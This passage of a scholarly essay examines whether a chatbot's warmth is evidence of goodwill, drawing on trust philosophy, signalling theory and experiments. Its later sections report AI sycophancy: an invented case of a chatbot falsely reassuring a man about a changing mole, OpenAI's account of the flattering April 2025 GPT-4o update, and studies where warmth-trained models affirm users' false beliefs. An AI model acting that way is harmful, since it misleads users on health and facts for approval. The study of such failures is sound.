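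This covers many ordinary cases that the goodwill account explains poorly. Kelsall (2022), in *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*, gives the example of a politician who promises to legalise gay marriage. She has never heard of most of the people who vote for her, so it seems odd to say that they rely on her goodwill toward them, but they can reasonably expect her to make their interest in the matter her own. They may not mind much if she does this partly to win the next election.

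A desire to keep a relationship going gives someone a reason to look after the interests whose neglect would end it, but those may not be all the interests that matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sexist employer who daydreams about the women who work for him. They have an interest in not being treated that way, but because they don't know about the daydreams, he can disregard that interest without losing any of them as employees.

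Hardin could reply that he was writing about interests "in the relevant matter". On that reading, the employer might be trustworthy about wages and holidays but untrustworthy about something else. This reply is fair, but it leaves Hardin with little to say about relationships in which people care about the motive itself. Kelsall imagines that Charlie promises to keep his friend John's secret and keeps it. Charlie doesn't like John at all, but wants to stay close to him because John is rich and well connected. Otherwise, he would reveal the secret. Charlie has perfectly encapsulated John's interest in secrecy, but John would still be deeply hurt to learn Charlie's motive.

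A provider that treats users well to keep them is in much the same position as the employer. It has good reason to prevent problems that would make users cancel, such as outages, insults, obvious mistakes and leaks of private messages that reach the newspapers. It has less reason to prevent harms that users are unlikely to notice or to blame on the product, such as a gradual loss of confidence in their own judgement.

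The user's interest in leaving is especially awkward for Hardin's account. Suppose someone has been talking to a chatbot every night since a divorce and would now be better off seeing friends. A wish for the relationship to continue can't be a reason to help her end it. A good physiotherapist wants her patients to stop needing her even though she loses a fee each time, so that wish must come from something other than the fee.

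Like Baier's shopkeeper, the provider may still employ people who want its customers to be well, and most of the time this doesn't reduce its profits. Users can infer from the profit motive which of their interests are at risk, but not how much weight the company would give those interests if it had to choose. Masotti argues that apps such as Replika, a chatbot companion, are machines for maximising subscriptions, but is a little too quick to conclude from this that their purpose is clearly out of line with users' values.

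### When caring stops paying

Richard Holton's confidence trickster relied on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Holton also observed that someone who only pretends to believe something stops when the need to pretend ends. For example, a lodger might pretend to believe in his landlady's ghost to stay on good terms with her. He avoids the back stairs while she is at home but uses them when she goes on holiday, whereas a lodger who really believed in the ghost would keep avoiding them.

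By the same idea, an agent has goodwill toward you if it would still give weight to your good when doing so no longer brought it any reward or protected it from any penalty. This criterion is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what the agent would do in circumstances that may never arise. Kant's shopkeeper fails it if he would overcharge the child once he could do so safely. Charlie, as described, fails it because he would give the secret away if John lost his money.

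Gold uses a similar idea to separate strong trustworthiness, which requires some motive beyond narrow self-interest, from weak trustworthiness, which can come from any motive. Strong trustworthiness holds up across a wider range of circumstances. Two firms that can expect it from each other can leave gaps in their contract, while firms that can expect only the weak kind need a clause for every eventuality, because each will behave well only where some clause makes it worthwhile.

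People sometimes behave well when they gain nothing by it, as economists have found in experiments. In the trust game, one player receives $10 and may send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter multiplies whatever the first player sends, and the second player then decides how much to return. They play only once, so a selfish second player would return nothing, and a first player who expected this would send nothing. In the original experiment, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe ran in 1995, nearly all the first players sent something, and the average was over $5. About a third of the second players returned more than the first player had sent them. The players were anonymous to one another and to the experimenters, so a generous player couldn't expect to be admired for it.

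The experiment shows that selfishness doesn't explain everything people do, but it is weaker evidence of goodwill. A player might return the money because he thinks it fair, with no concern for the stranger who sent it. Gold's strong trustworthiness is broader than goodwill for the same reason, and it even includes people who behave well to win esteem. Maggie Tulliver would meet a criterion that took away only the money, so a criterion for goodwill has to require that people behave well even when they would gain neither money nor esteem.

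Hochschild describes a real case that is less clear-cut. Beth Israel Hospital in Boston, once a model of nursing care, merged with another hospital and reorganised. It laid off staff, moved nurses from unit to unit, and gave jobs like feeding elderly patients to cheaper, untrained workers. Encouraging a patient to eat, listening to his story or patting his arm lost importance because none of it appeared on the medical charts. According to Hochschild, nurses and aides kept doing these things after the hospital stopped giving them credit for it, although they had to rush and some tried to detach themselves. They may still have had some reward in their patients' thanks.

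This case also shows how easy it is to misapply the criterion. The nurses would presumably have stopped coming in if the hospital had stopped paying them, but that would have shown only that they needed the income. The right comparison changes only what a nurse gains *by being kind*. If she earns the same for brisk care as for gentle care, and gives gentle care, her wage doesn't explain the gentleness.

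Kelsall uses two examples from *Dracula* to challenge any purely counterfactual account of goodwill. Renfield serves Count Dracula out of fear and a desire for immortality, and Kelsall stipulates that nothing could defeat these motives. Van Helsing is a true friend to Mina and Jonathan Harker, but in some very unlikely circumstances someone could persuade him to abandon them. If goodwill depended only on how many circumstances someone would stay loyal in, Renfield would have more of it than Van Helsing. Kelsall accepts that Renfield is in one sense more trustworthy, but thinks that the trust between friends is of a better kind.

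The mistake is to count circumstances without asking what changes in them. If Renfield no longer feared Dracula and no longer wanted to live forever, he would have no reason to obey, which is why Dracula has to maintain both the fear and the promise. Van Helsing gets no comparable reward for helping the Harkers. He might give in to enough pressure against helping them, but that only shows that his goodwill has limits, as everyone's does. The counterfactual criterion works as a test of whether someone would still care without being rewarded for it, but not as a demand that they resist every possible bribe.

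Its real weakness is that a pretender may never meet the circumstances that would expose him. John may stay rich all his life, and Charlie may die without revealing his secret. Charlie would then never have behaved differently from a friend. Kelsall's point that John would be hurt to find out suggests that the difference still matters, but John has no way of observing it.

John could try to remove Charlie's need to pretend by telling him that his own fortune is gone. This works only if Charlie believes him. If Charlie suspects a test, he will think he still needs to pretend, and he will be more loyal than ever. Even if he believed John and stayed loyal, that wouldn't quite prove his goodwill, since people also carry on out of habit. A shopkeeper who was polite for money for forty years may stay polite in retirement without having come to like anyone.

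### Someone to complain to

All of this may seem too much to find out about someone before trusting him with something small, such as a borrowed lawnmower. Katherine Hawley's account does not require it, because it defines being trustworthy as keeping your commitments, whatever your motive. Kelsall illustrates the account with a Christian who vows to help a beggar in his hour of need. She bears him no particular goodwill and regards charity as her religious duty. If she turns him away when that hour comes, she has betrayed him, because she led him to count on her, and he can say so without knowing her motives.

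Commitments have the advantage of being public, or at least shared. A shopkeeper who advertises a fixed price has told customers what they can hold him to. A nurse takes on duties to her patients when she takes the job, and those duties still apply on a bad night. Passengers expect a flight attendant to get them out of a burning aircraft whether or not she meant her smile. The trickster fails by this standard, however fond of the widow he has become, because he promised to look after her money and never intended to.

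Charlie is the hardest case for the commitment criterion because he promised to keep a secret and kept it. Kelsall replies that people always trust someone *as* something, such as a friend, a doctor or a stranger, and that the role determines which motives they may expect. John trusted Charlie as a friend, and friends act from goodwill. If Charlie's commitment was to keep the secret as a friend would, he didn't really meet that commitment. The Christian, by contrast, did everything the beggar could ask, because he trusted her as a Christian and never expected affection.

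This account explains well when goodwill matters, but it is less help in finding out whether someone has it. To know whether Charlie kept the commitment John cared about, we would have to know Charlie's motive, or what he would do if John became poor, and the commitment itself doesn't reveal either. A commitment that someone can be held to is often a sensible substitute for goodwill, but it isn't evidence of goodwill, since customers who count on a shopkeeper to sell safe food may be relying only on his fear of the courts.

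### Without asking what the machine feels

The feeling criterion is close to useless for AI at present. Masotti assumes that current systems have no emotions, citing a view that emotions require a living body that regulates itself to survive. Anyone who rejects that view has to say what a feeling requires instead, and whether a chatbot has it. Those questions may stay open for a long time, and people are already asking chatbots for advice. The example of the tired nurse suggests that a feeling is neither necessary for goodwill nor enough to make someone safe to trust, so the answers would matter less than they seem to.

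Motives are a partial exception. Masotti reviews the main accounts of trustworthy AI and argues that most current systems satisfy none of them, in part because they can't act for the right reasons. He compares them to calculators, which don't take our reliance on them as a reason to give one answer over another. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike a calculator, may well answer more carefully if the user says she is about to act on its answer. Masotti could reply that reacting to her words is not the same as treating her reliance as a reason. That dispute may be no easier to settle than the one about feeling.

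Researchers can still ask the more modest question of what explains a system's answers. They can keep a user's medical problem the same, change only what she seems to want to hear, and see whether the advice changes. If it does, her apparent wishes caused the change, since her health stayed the same. Researchers can use this test to look for the difference between Maggie's wanting Tom to enjoy the jam puff and her wanting him to be pleased with her, without deciding whether the machine wants anything.

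The counterfactual criterion applies most directly. A chatbot draws no salary, so "when caring stops paying" has to mean a conflict case, a situation in which what is good for the user differs from what earns the provider money or from what training rewarded. Training can reward behavior that earns the provider nothing. A charity might make no money from its chatbot but still have trained it on users' approval, so that it flatters them. The criterion also applies to the provider's decisions, such as whether to keep a feature that raises revenue but harms some users. A system that kept doing what was good for users in many conflict cases would have passed the test that Charlie fails. Someone who thinks that only a conscious being can have a motive could accept this and still deny that the system had goodwill, but they would have to admit that it didn't behave like a trickster. The criterion's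 weakness remains, since a system might behave well in every conflict case that anyone had thought to try and still behave badly in others.

Commitments don't require feelings either, but only the provider can make them and answer for them. A court can fine a company, and customers can leave it, but it is hard to say what holding the chatbot itself to account would mean. How much a commitment can do also depends on which of Kelsall's roles is involved. Someone who treats a bank's chatbot as a clerk needs it to be accurate about her account, and the bank can promise her that. The maker of a companion app tells its customer that she has a friend, but it could keep every promise in its terms of service without that being true.

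## Why a warm manner is weak evidence of goodwill

John could not tell from Charlie's behaviour that the friendship was false, and a chatbot user has a similar difficulty. She can see that its replies are kind, but not why. The more often a system that would let her down would reply just as kindly, the less she should conclude from the kindness.

### Hidden qualities and visible signs

*Trust in Signs*, a 2001 essay by the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta, treats trust as a problem of reading signs. Beckert (2005) summarises their argument in *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets*. The qualities that make someone trustworthy, such as honesty or good nature, are hidden from the person deciding whether to trust. Bacharach and Gambetta call these qualities *krypta*. The truster can see only the *manifesta*, or visible signs, which include clothes,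 body language, ways of speaking and, for a company, its logo. A mimic shows the signs of a quality without having it. Gambetta and a colleague later applied the idea to taxi drivers in New York and Belfast, who must judge very quickly whether a stranger is safe to pick up.

Most theories of trust concentrate on the person deciding whether to trust. Beckert thinks this neglects the other person's earlier effort to seem trustworthy. That person gains from being trusted whether or not he is honest. A roofer who wants your deposit will arrive on time in a clean van and admire your garden, whether he plans to start work or disappear with the money. This also makes it hard for an honest roofer to show that he is honest, because a crook can do the same things.

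*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models mimicry as a game in which the amount of mimicry and the effort people put into detecting it depend on each other. In the model, the rate of mimicry ends up depending on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on how much the mimics want to pass. If the checks are even moderately accurate, there may be few mimics when the stakes are very high. This is not encouraging for chatbot users, who have no obvious way to check a kind reply and may not want to.

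### What a mimic can't afford

Bacharach and Gambetta argue that a sign is informative when displaying it is worthwhile for people who have the hidden quality but not for mimics. They took this condition from the economist Michael Spence, who wrote in 1973 about employers trying to identify good workers. A diploma helps employers only if good workers find it easier to earn than bad workers do. *Signalling theory*, a short summary by the Italian research group LABSS, applies the condition by advising people to believe only actions that would-be fakers cannot take.

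A sign can meet this condition because it costs mimics more. In *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, Przepiorka and Diekmann give the example of a used-car dealer who can't afford to put a three-year guarantee on a car he knows to be a lemon, but could put one on a sound car at little cost. Or the sign may cost everyone the same but honest people gain more from being trusted, as in Przepiorka and Diekmann's formal model.

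Suppose the honest roofer makes £600 from each job, and after each one there is an 80% chance that you'll hire him again. He can expect five jobs from you on average (1 divided by 0.2), worth £3,000. The crook will take a £1,000 deposit and never come back. Suppose also that either of them could mend your gutters for free before asking for the deposit, which would cost him £1,500. The honest roofer would still make £1,500 overall, but the crook would lose £500, so only the honest one has a reason to offer.

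Any sign that costs between £1,000 and £3,000 would separate the two roofers in this way. In Przepiorka and Diekmann's notation, the condition is

*R*/(1 − δ) − *P* > *c* > *T* − *P*

where *c* is the cost of the sign, *R* is the honest person's gain from each dealing, δ is the chance of another dealing, and *T* is what a cheat takes. *P* is what either of them gets if nobody trusts him, which in this example is nothing. Admiring your garden costs both roofers about a minute, so it falls far below the range.

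If a roofer offers you free gutters, that is good evidence that he expects to work for you again, but much weaker evidence that he cares about you. The kind of roofer Russell Hardin described would make the same offer just to keep your business. An expensive gesture is evidence only of whatever makes it worth the money. If a provider spends heavily on giving its chatbot a pleasant manner, that suggests it expects to earn the money back, whether it wants to help people or keep them talking.

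Costly signals can also be a waste. Przepiorka and Diekmann ran trust games in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland in which the player asking for trust could first spend money on a signal. This option didn't increase overall trust, and under certain conditions it reduced it. They think this was because many players with an incentive to cheat behaved well anyway, which made the signal less useful.

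### Two hundred chatbots

Few signs completely separate honest people from mimics, but a sign can still be useful if it is more common among the honest. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how useful. You multiply the initial odds that someone is honest by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that an honest person would show the sign divided by the chance that a dishonest one would. The result is the updated odds that they are honest.

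Here, a "caring" system is one that would put the user's good first even in a conflict case, whatever it does or doesn't feel. Suppose a user talks once to each of 200 systems, and half of them are caring but she doesn't know which. These figures and those below are invented, but the reasoning would be the same with real ones.

Suppose a user has 200 conversations with AI systems, half of them with systems that care about her. If caring and uncaring systems are both warm 95% of the time, 190 of the conversations will be warm, and 95 of those will be with caring systems. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability that a warm system is caring stays at 50%.

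Now suppose that caring systems are warm 90% of the time and uncaring ones 99%. This could happen if caring systems were sometimes blunt when bluntness would help, while training had rewarded uncaring ones for almost always sounding kind. She would have 90 warm conversations with caring systems and 99 with uncaring ones. Only about 48% of her warm conversations (90 out of 189) would be with caring systems, so warmth would be very slight evidence *against* care.

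Two percentage points aren't many, but they could matter to a close decision. In a version of the trust game that Beckert uses, the truster gains 1 if the other player honours her trust, loses 1 if he exploits it, and gets 0 if she stays out. She therefore gains on average by trusting him only if the chance that he is honest is above 50%.

None of this shows that warm systems are uncaring. If a warm reply is equally likely from a caring or an uncaring system (a likelihood ratio of 1), a user who already had good reason to be 80% sure that a system cares could remain 80% sure after the reply, but her confidence would rest entirely on her earlier reasons. A thousand more such replies wouldn't add to it. Even if one warm reply were slightly informative, a thousand wouldn't be a thousand independent pieces of evidence, since they would all come from the same training and the same hidden instructions.

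A curt reply could be surprisingly good evidence of care. With the figures of 90% and 99%, the user would have ten curt conversations with caring systems for every one with an uncaring system, so curtness would raise the probability of care to about 91%. But if providers noticed that users took bluntness for integrity, they could make their models blunt as easily as charming, and curtness would stop being good evidence. The sociologist Erving Goffman, whom Beckert quotes, described a "demoralizing oscillation of interpretation" in people who suspect that an opponent has planned even his most convincing signs.

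### What kindness costs a person

Warmth from another person is usually better evidence of goodwill than an AI's warm manner, because it takes time and attention. A friend who sits beside your hospital bed for an afternoon gives up other things she could have done. If she asks how your sister's interview went, she must have listened when you mentioned it two weeks ago and thought it worth remembering.

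Some signs of warmth are hard to control. Social Science Bites' *Diego Gambetta on Signaling Theory* (2021) points out that much of what people tell others about themselves is nonverbal, and that many of these messages are deliberate. But few people can blush at will, and it is difficult to hide boredom for a whole afternoon.

People do fake warmth. Hochschild's flight attendants smiled for a wage, and the trickster took the widow to lunch. But those lunches took his time as well as his money. While he listened to her stories he couldn't listen to anyone else's, so he had to choose victims with enough savings to make this worthwhile. This gives some protection to people with little to steal. It is also a reason to think well of someone who has been patient with you for years with nothing to gain.

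A chatbot can appear warm without most of this effort. A kind sentence costs a provider about as much to generate as a cold one of the same length, and the same model can generate kind messages for a great many people in one afternoon. A chatbot can ask about your sister's interview without being interested in her, because the software can store what a user says and use it in a later conversation. It also has no facial expressions to control. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that the lack of facial expressions and gaze in text chat makes people less self-conscious and more willing to confide. They compare chatbots to highly skilled salespeople whose objectives come from the organisation that deploys them. The comparison is useful, though a human salesperson has bad days when a customer might notice that the friendliness is forced.

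A provider can even add the appearance of effort. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of a chatbot whose response speed varied to mimic human pauses. A friend who pauses before answering a difficult question may be thinking about it, but this chatbot paused because the researchers had designed it to. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that AI agents can generate confidence, warmth and apparent empathy independently of any competence they have demonstrated.

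### An apology with a label

People already seem to discount warm words when they know a machine helped someone write them. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues tested this in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), which reports two studies with 399 people in total. In the first, 119 participants imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend and hearing harsh criticism of it at a community meeting. They then read a message in which the friend either apologised or blamed them. Half the participants saw a label on the message saying that parts of it "were written with the help of AI".

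The participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to communicate like this, on a scale from 1 to 9. Khadpe and colleagues divided the rating for a warm person by the sum of the two ratings. A score of 0.5 means that the message doesn't help distinguish a warm sender from a cold one. This is the same calculation as in the chatbot example with even odds, except that it uses people's impressions instead of real frequencies.

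The apology scored 0.75 on average without the label and 0.50 with it, so the label removed all of the apology's value as a sign of warmth. The average score for the message of blame rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, but this change was not statistically significant.

In the second study, 280 people rated the friend's warmth on a seven-point scale. The label lowered the rating from 5.83 to 4.75 after an apology, and from 5.59 to 4.76 after a message of thanks. It made no significant difference after a boast or an accusation. The participants didn't generally regard using AI as a mark of bad character. When Khadpe and colleagues asked why the friend had used it, about half of the 145 reasons given were that he needed help finding the right words, and only nine were that he didn't care about the recipient. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label weakens a message as evidence of character,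 whether the message is kind or unkind. They suggest that the effort of putting a feeling into words normally helps show that the feeling is genuine.

ChatGPT had written all the messages, including the unlabelled ones. Participants who took the unlabelled apology as a sign of warmth were therefore relying on effort that nobody had made. They could hardly have known this from the text, since the labelled and unlabelled versions had the same wording.

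These situations were imaginary and involved a human sender. A friend who gets help with an apology may still be sorry, and most participants gave him the benefit of the doubt. Users might discount a chatbot's apology more heavily because there is no such person behind it, or less heavily because they aren't comparing it with something a friend could have written himself.

### Could trained warmth go with real help?

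A sign can be easy to produce and still be informative. Smoke is good evidence of fire because the same process produces both, and a defender of warm chatbots could argue that training likewise links warmth with helpfulness. When people compare two answers, they may prefer the one that is both kinder and more useful, so training a system on their choices could improve both qualities. A system that can detect that a user is frightened may be able to give her better-suited advice as well as a gentler reply. A developer that takes care over its model's manners might also take care over how the model treats people when nobody is checking.

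This is a good reply, and signalling theory alone can't refute it. Beckert, discussing Bacharach and Gambetta, says that how closely signs match hidden qualities is ultimately an empirical question. If caring systems were warm 95% of the time and uncaring ones 60%, a warm response would raise the probability that a system cares from 50% to about 61%.

Providers can gain by producing warmth without care. Beckert observes that people who want to be trusted are increasingly aware of which signs work and invest more in producing them. As the signs multiply, it gets harder to tell which are genuine. He also cites the economist Partha Dasgupta's point that a dishonest person may be able to spend more on signs of trustworthiness than an honest one. Suppose warmth and care did go together in the first chatbots, and users learned to choose the warm ones. Every other provider would then have a reason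 to make its chatbot warm, and the connection would weaken.

A model's warmth is easy to separate from its other good qualities. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used written instructions to make a single Gemini model warm but incompetent, cold but capable, or any other combination of warmth and competence. This shows that a company deploying a model can use a prompt to make it warm without making it competent. It doesn't show how often warmth and helpfulness go together in the products people use. To find that out, researchers would need to compare how warm many systems are with how those systems act in conflict cases. Experiments that test whether training a model to be warmer makes it less accurate provide part of the answer.

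### What warmth does to users' trust

If users reasoned by Bayes' theorem and thought that caring and uncaring systems were equally warm, a warm manner would not affect their trust. In experiments, warmth does affect trust, but less than many people fear.

Kadambi and colleagues asked 115 people, with an average age of about 21, to talk to a chatbot about biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or their relationships. Each person had 18 interactions. For 58 of the participants, they varied the chatbot's warmth and competence between minimal, medium and maximal levels. For the other 57, they varied its cognitive empathy (seeming to understand what the user felt) and its affective empathy (seeming to share it). Participants gave ratings on seven-point scales after every two interactions. The table shows how far the ratings rose between the minimal and maximal levels.

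| Quality varied | Trust | Human-likeness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.60 | 1.31 | 0.76 |
| Competence | 2.31 | no significant effect | 0.41 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Affective empathy | no significant effect | 0.49 | 0.27 |

Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Between the minimal and maximal levels, participants' ratings of the chatbot's warmth rose by 2.8 points and their ratings of its competence rose by 3.0, so the difference wasn't simply because changes in competence were easier to notice. Warmth also made the chatbot seem 0.4 points more competent, so some of warmth's effect on trust may come from a halo effect like the one Edward Thorndike found among army officers.

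Almost all of the small gain in trust from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels. Trust did not differ significantly between the medium and maximal levels. This is roughly what one would expect if people had come to regard some friendliness as normal for a chatbot.

The participants felt slightly closer to a chatbot that seemed to share their feelings, but they didn't trust it more. This finding on affective empathy fits poorly with Gulati and Oliver's argument that expressions of empathy lead users to respond socially and bypass critical evaluation. But because competence mattered so much, the trust ratings may mostly reflect what Annette Baier would have called reliance.

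Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used money to measure trust. Their two experiments included 3,500 people in ten countries, but only the second, with 2,400 participants in six countries, tested the effects on trust. Everyone chatted about everyday subjects with a version of GPT-4o. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally, expressed warmth and empathy, and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike had a robot emoji and mostly kept to the facts.

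Participants rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale, and they wrote more to it. But in a trust game with real incentives, they entrusted almost exactly as much to the least humanlike version (p = 0.97). This doesn't prove there was no effect, but a comparison of about 1,200 people would probably have revealed a large one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust depends on whether people think a system is competent and shares their goals. Their changes to the chatbot didn't significantly affect how competent it seemed.

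Results in some countries differed from the average. Humanlike design increased reported trust in Brazil and reduced it in Japan. These were exploratory comparisons among many, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The Japanese result also came from a version with the human emoji, the name and the pauses but without the added warmth, so it isn't evidence that warmth put people off.

The first of these experiments shows why it is risky to infer too much from what people say about a chatbot's inner life. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people to rate the chatbot on a list of qualities, 78% rated it as empathetic and 75% as conscious. When they asked an open question about what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 5.5% mentioned empathy, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People may agree that a chatbot is empathetic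 when asked, without having thought much about it during the conversation.

A trickster needs his victim to act, so a high rating is not enough for him. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) studied whether warmth changed people's decisions. They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about Harborview, an invented city facing flooding, where experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. The participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Then they talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards they decided again.

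All versions of the assistant used the same arguments. The warm versions added some emojis and praise for the participant's question. Some versions also explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies, which Yazan and colleagues call contextualization.

On its own, warmth made the assistant less persuasive. The warm assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts by about seven points less than the plain one did, and contextualization alone had a similar effect. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise or tailoring may have looked like an attempt to persuade, though they didn't test this. The result for warmth is fairly fragile (p = 0.031) and was no longer significant when they adjusted for the length and readability of the answers.

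Neither warmth nor contextualization had a detectable effect on trust. But compliments and emojis are a superficial form of warmth, and participants had already rated the neutral assistants 4.5 out of 7 for warmth. The experiment therefore compared a fairly warm assistant with a warmer one, and Kadambi and colleagues also found that this kind of change didn't increase trust. Participants also had nothing at stake in Harborview, and half finished the study in about twelve minutes, whereas Madoff's clients had known him for years and had their savings at stake.

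The assistant's manner made no detectable difference to people's decisions. The plain version, which didn't praise people's questions or use emojis, changed their minds about as often as the others. Among people who had first approved the experts' budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used. Fewer than 10% of those who had first rejected the budget later approved it.

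## Sycophancy: warmth trained on approval

The researchers in the Harborview experiment gave the warm and plain assistants the same arguments. Outside an experiment, training that makes a chatbot more pleasant can also change what it tells people. One common result is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to put agreeing with, flattering or validating users ahead of accuracy or their good. Ordinary people making fairly reasonable choices can produce it by accident, with no trickster involved.

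### Two answers about a mole

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that a mole on his back has changed shape, and adds that it's probably nothing. The model drafts two answers. In the first, it correctly tells him that most moles are harmless but a doctor should look at a changing one soon, which he doesn't want to hear. In the second, it comforts him with the false assurance that moles change all the time and he can stop worrying, and adds that he obviously takes good care of himself.

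The developer shows both answers to 100 raters, and 60 of them prefer the second, more comforting one. They mean no harm, but few of them are doctors and none will find out what happened to the mole.

The reward model (the second model, which learns to predict raters' choices) therefore gives the comforting answer a slightly higher score, just enough to predict a 60–40 split. While training the chatbot on these scores, the developer usually also penalises it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version of this calculation, training changes the odds of the comforting answer like this:

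new odds = old odds × (60/40)^*k*

where *k* is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. Say the chatbot originally gave the comforting answer 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4) and *k* is 10. Since 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58, the new odds are about 14 to 1, and the chatbot now gives the comforting answer about 94% of the time. A mild preference among the raters has become a near-certainty in the chatbot. If 60 raters had preferred the true answer, the same training would have made the comforting one very rare. Whether the mole is dangerous doesn't enter the calculation at all.

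These numbers are invented, and real training covers many kinds of question and uses other signals besides approval. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally describes the same process, in which people's comparisons lead to a biased reward, which leads to a more agreeable model. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training just described.) The paper also proposes fixing this by preventing training from increasing the model's agreement with users' stated views, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced.

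*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that no amount of preference data can solve the problem of sycophancy. When a rater has to say which of two answers is better, much of what she values is lost, but agreement with the user survives because it is easy to see and tends to accompany apparent quality. More data from similar raters wouldn't help, since asking another million people like the first 100 would only measure the 60% more precisely. But the claim is less convincing for preference data in general, because raters who were doctors, or who had time to look things up, might well have chosen the other answer.

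People seem to rate an assistant lower when it agrees with them less. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version had no special instructions, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the "objective" one was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then each used one version, either to discuss topics like a four-day week or to get feedback on emails they had written. The objective version scored lower on respectfulness and satisfaction than all the others, and lower on trustworthiness than the ordinary one.

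However, the sycophantic versions didn't score significantly higher than the ordinary one. People may dislike getting less agreement than they are used to, rather than want ever more flattery. The level they were used to was already fairly high, since the ordinary version agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one set of questions.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, something like the mole example happened with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the product's model, GPT-4o, on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company knew that something had gone wrong.

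According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them into impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI caused this unintentionally by combining several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made things worse by favouring agreeable replies.

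Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of users who had the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval, which it later called the wrong decision.

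The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether users liked the model, which is what the training had just rewarded. A swindler's references are similarly uninformative if they all come from clients who haven't yet tried to withdraw their money.

OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and described the withdrawn model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat such problems as a reason not to release a model.

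This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no figures for how sycophantic the model became or how much each change contributed. OpenAI has an interest in describing the episode as an accident, but it also admits that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and released the update despite its testers' doubts.

### Training models to be warmer

The GPT-4o update rewarded approval directly. But training a model only to *sound* warmer may also make it less accurate, even if nobody rewards it for agreeing. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o and four open models: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and Llama-70b.

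They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts exactly the same. They then trained each of the five models to imitate the warmer replies, in two passes through the data, and compared it with its original version.

The tests covered general knowledge, medical knowledge, and questions that invite common falsehoods or conspiracy theories. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the work (2026) gives the example of whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models correctly call the claim a hoax, but a warmer model might reply that coughing is an "interesting response".

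The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on the common falsehoods, 5.4 on the conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase on these plain questions was 7.43 points, well below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, it shrank to 5.24. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. Both kinds of model made more mistakes when the user stated a false belief, such as asking for the capital of France and saying she thinks it's London. But the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the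 originals', and 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. So the warm models did worst with people who were upset and mistaken, who are probably among those who most need a correct answer.

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained these results. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and arithmetic, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 6.99 points.

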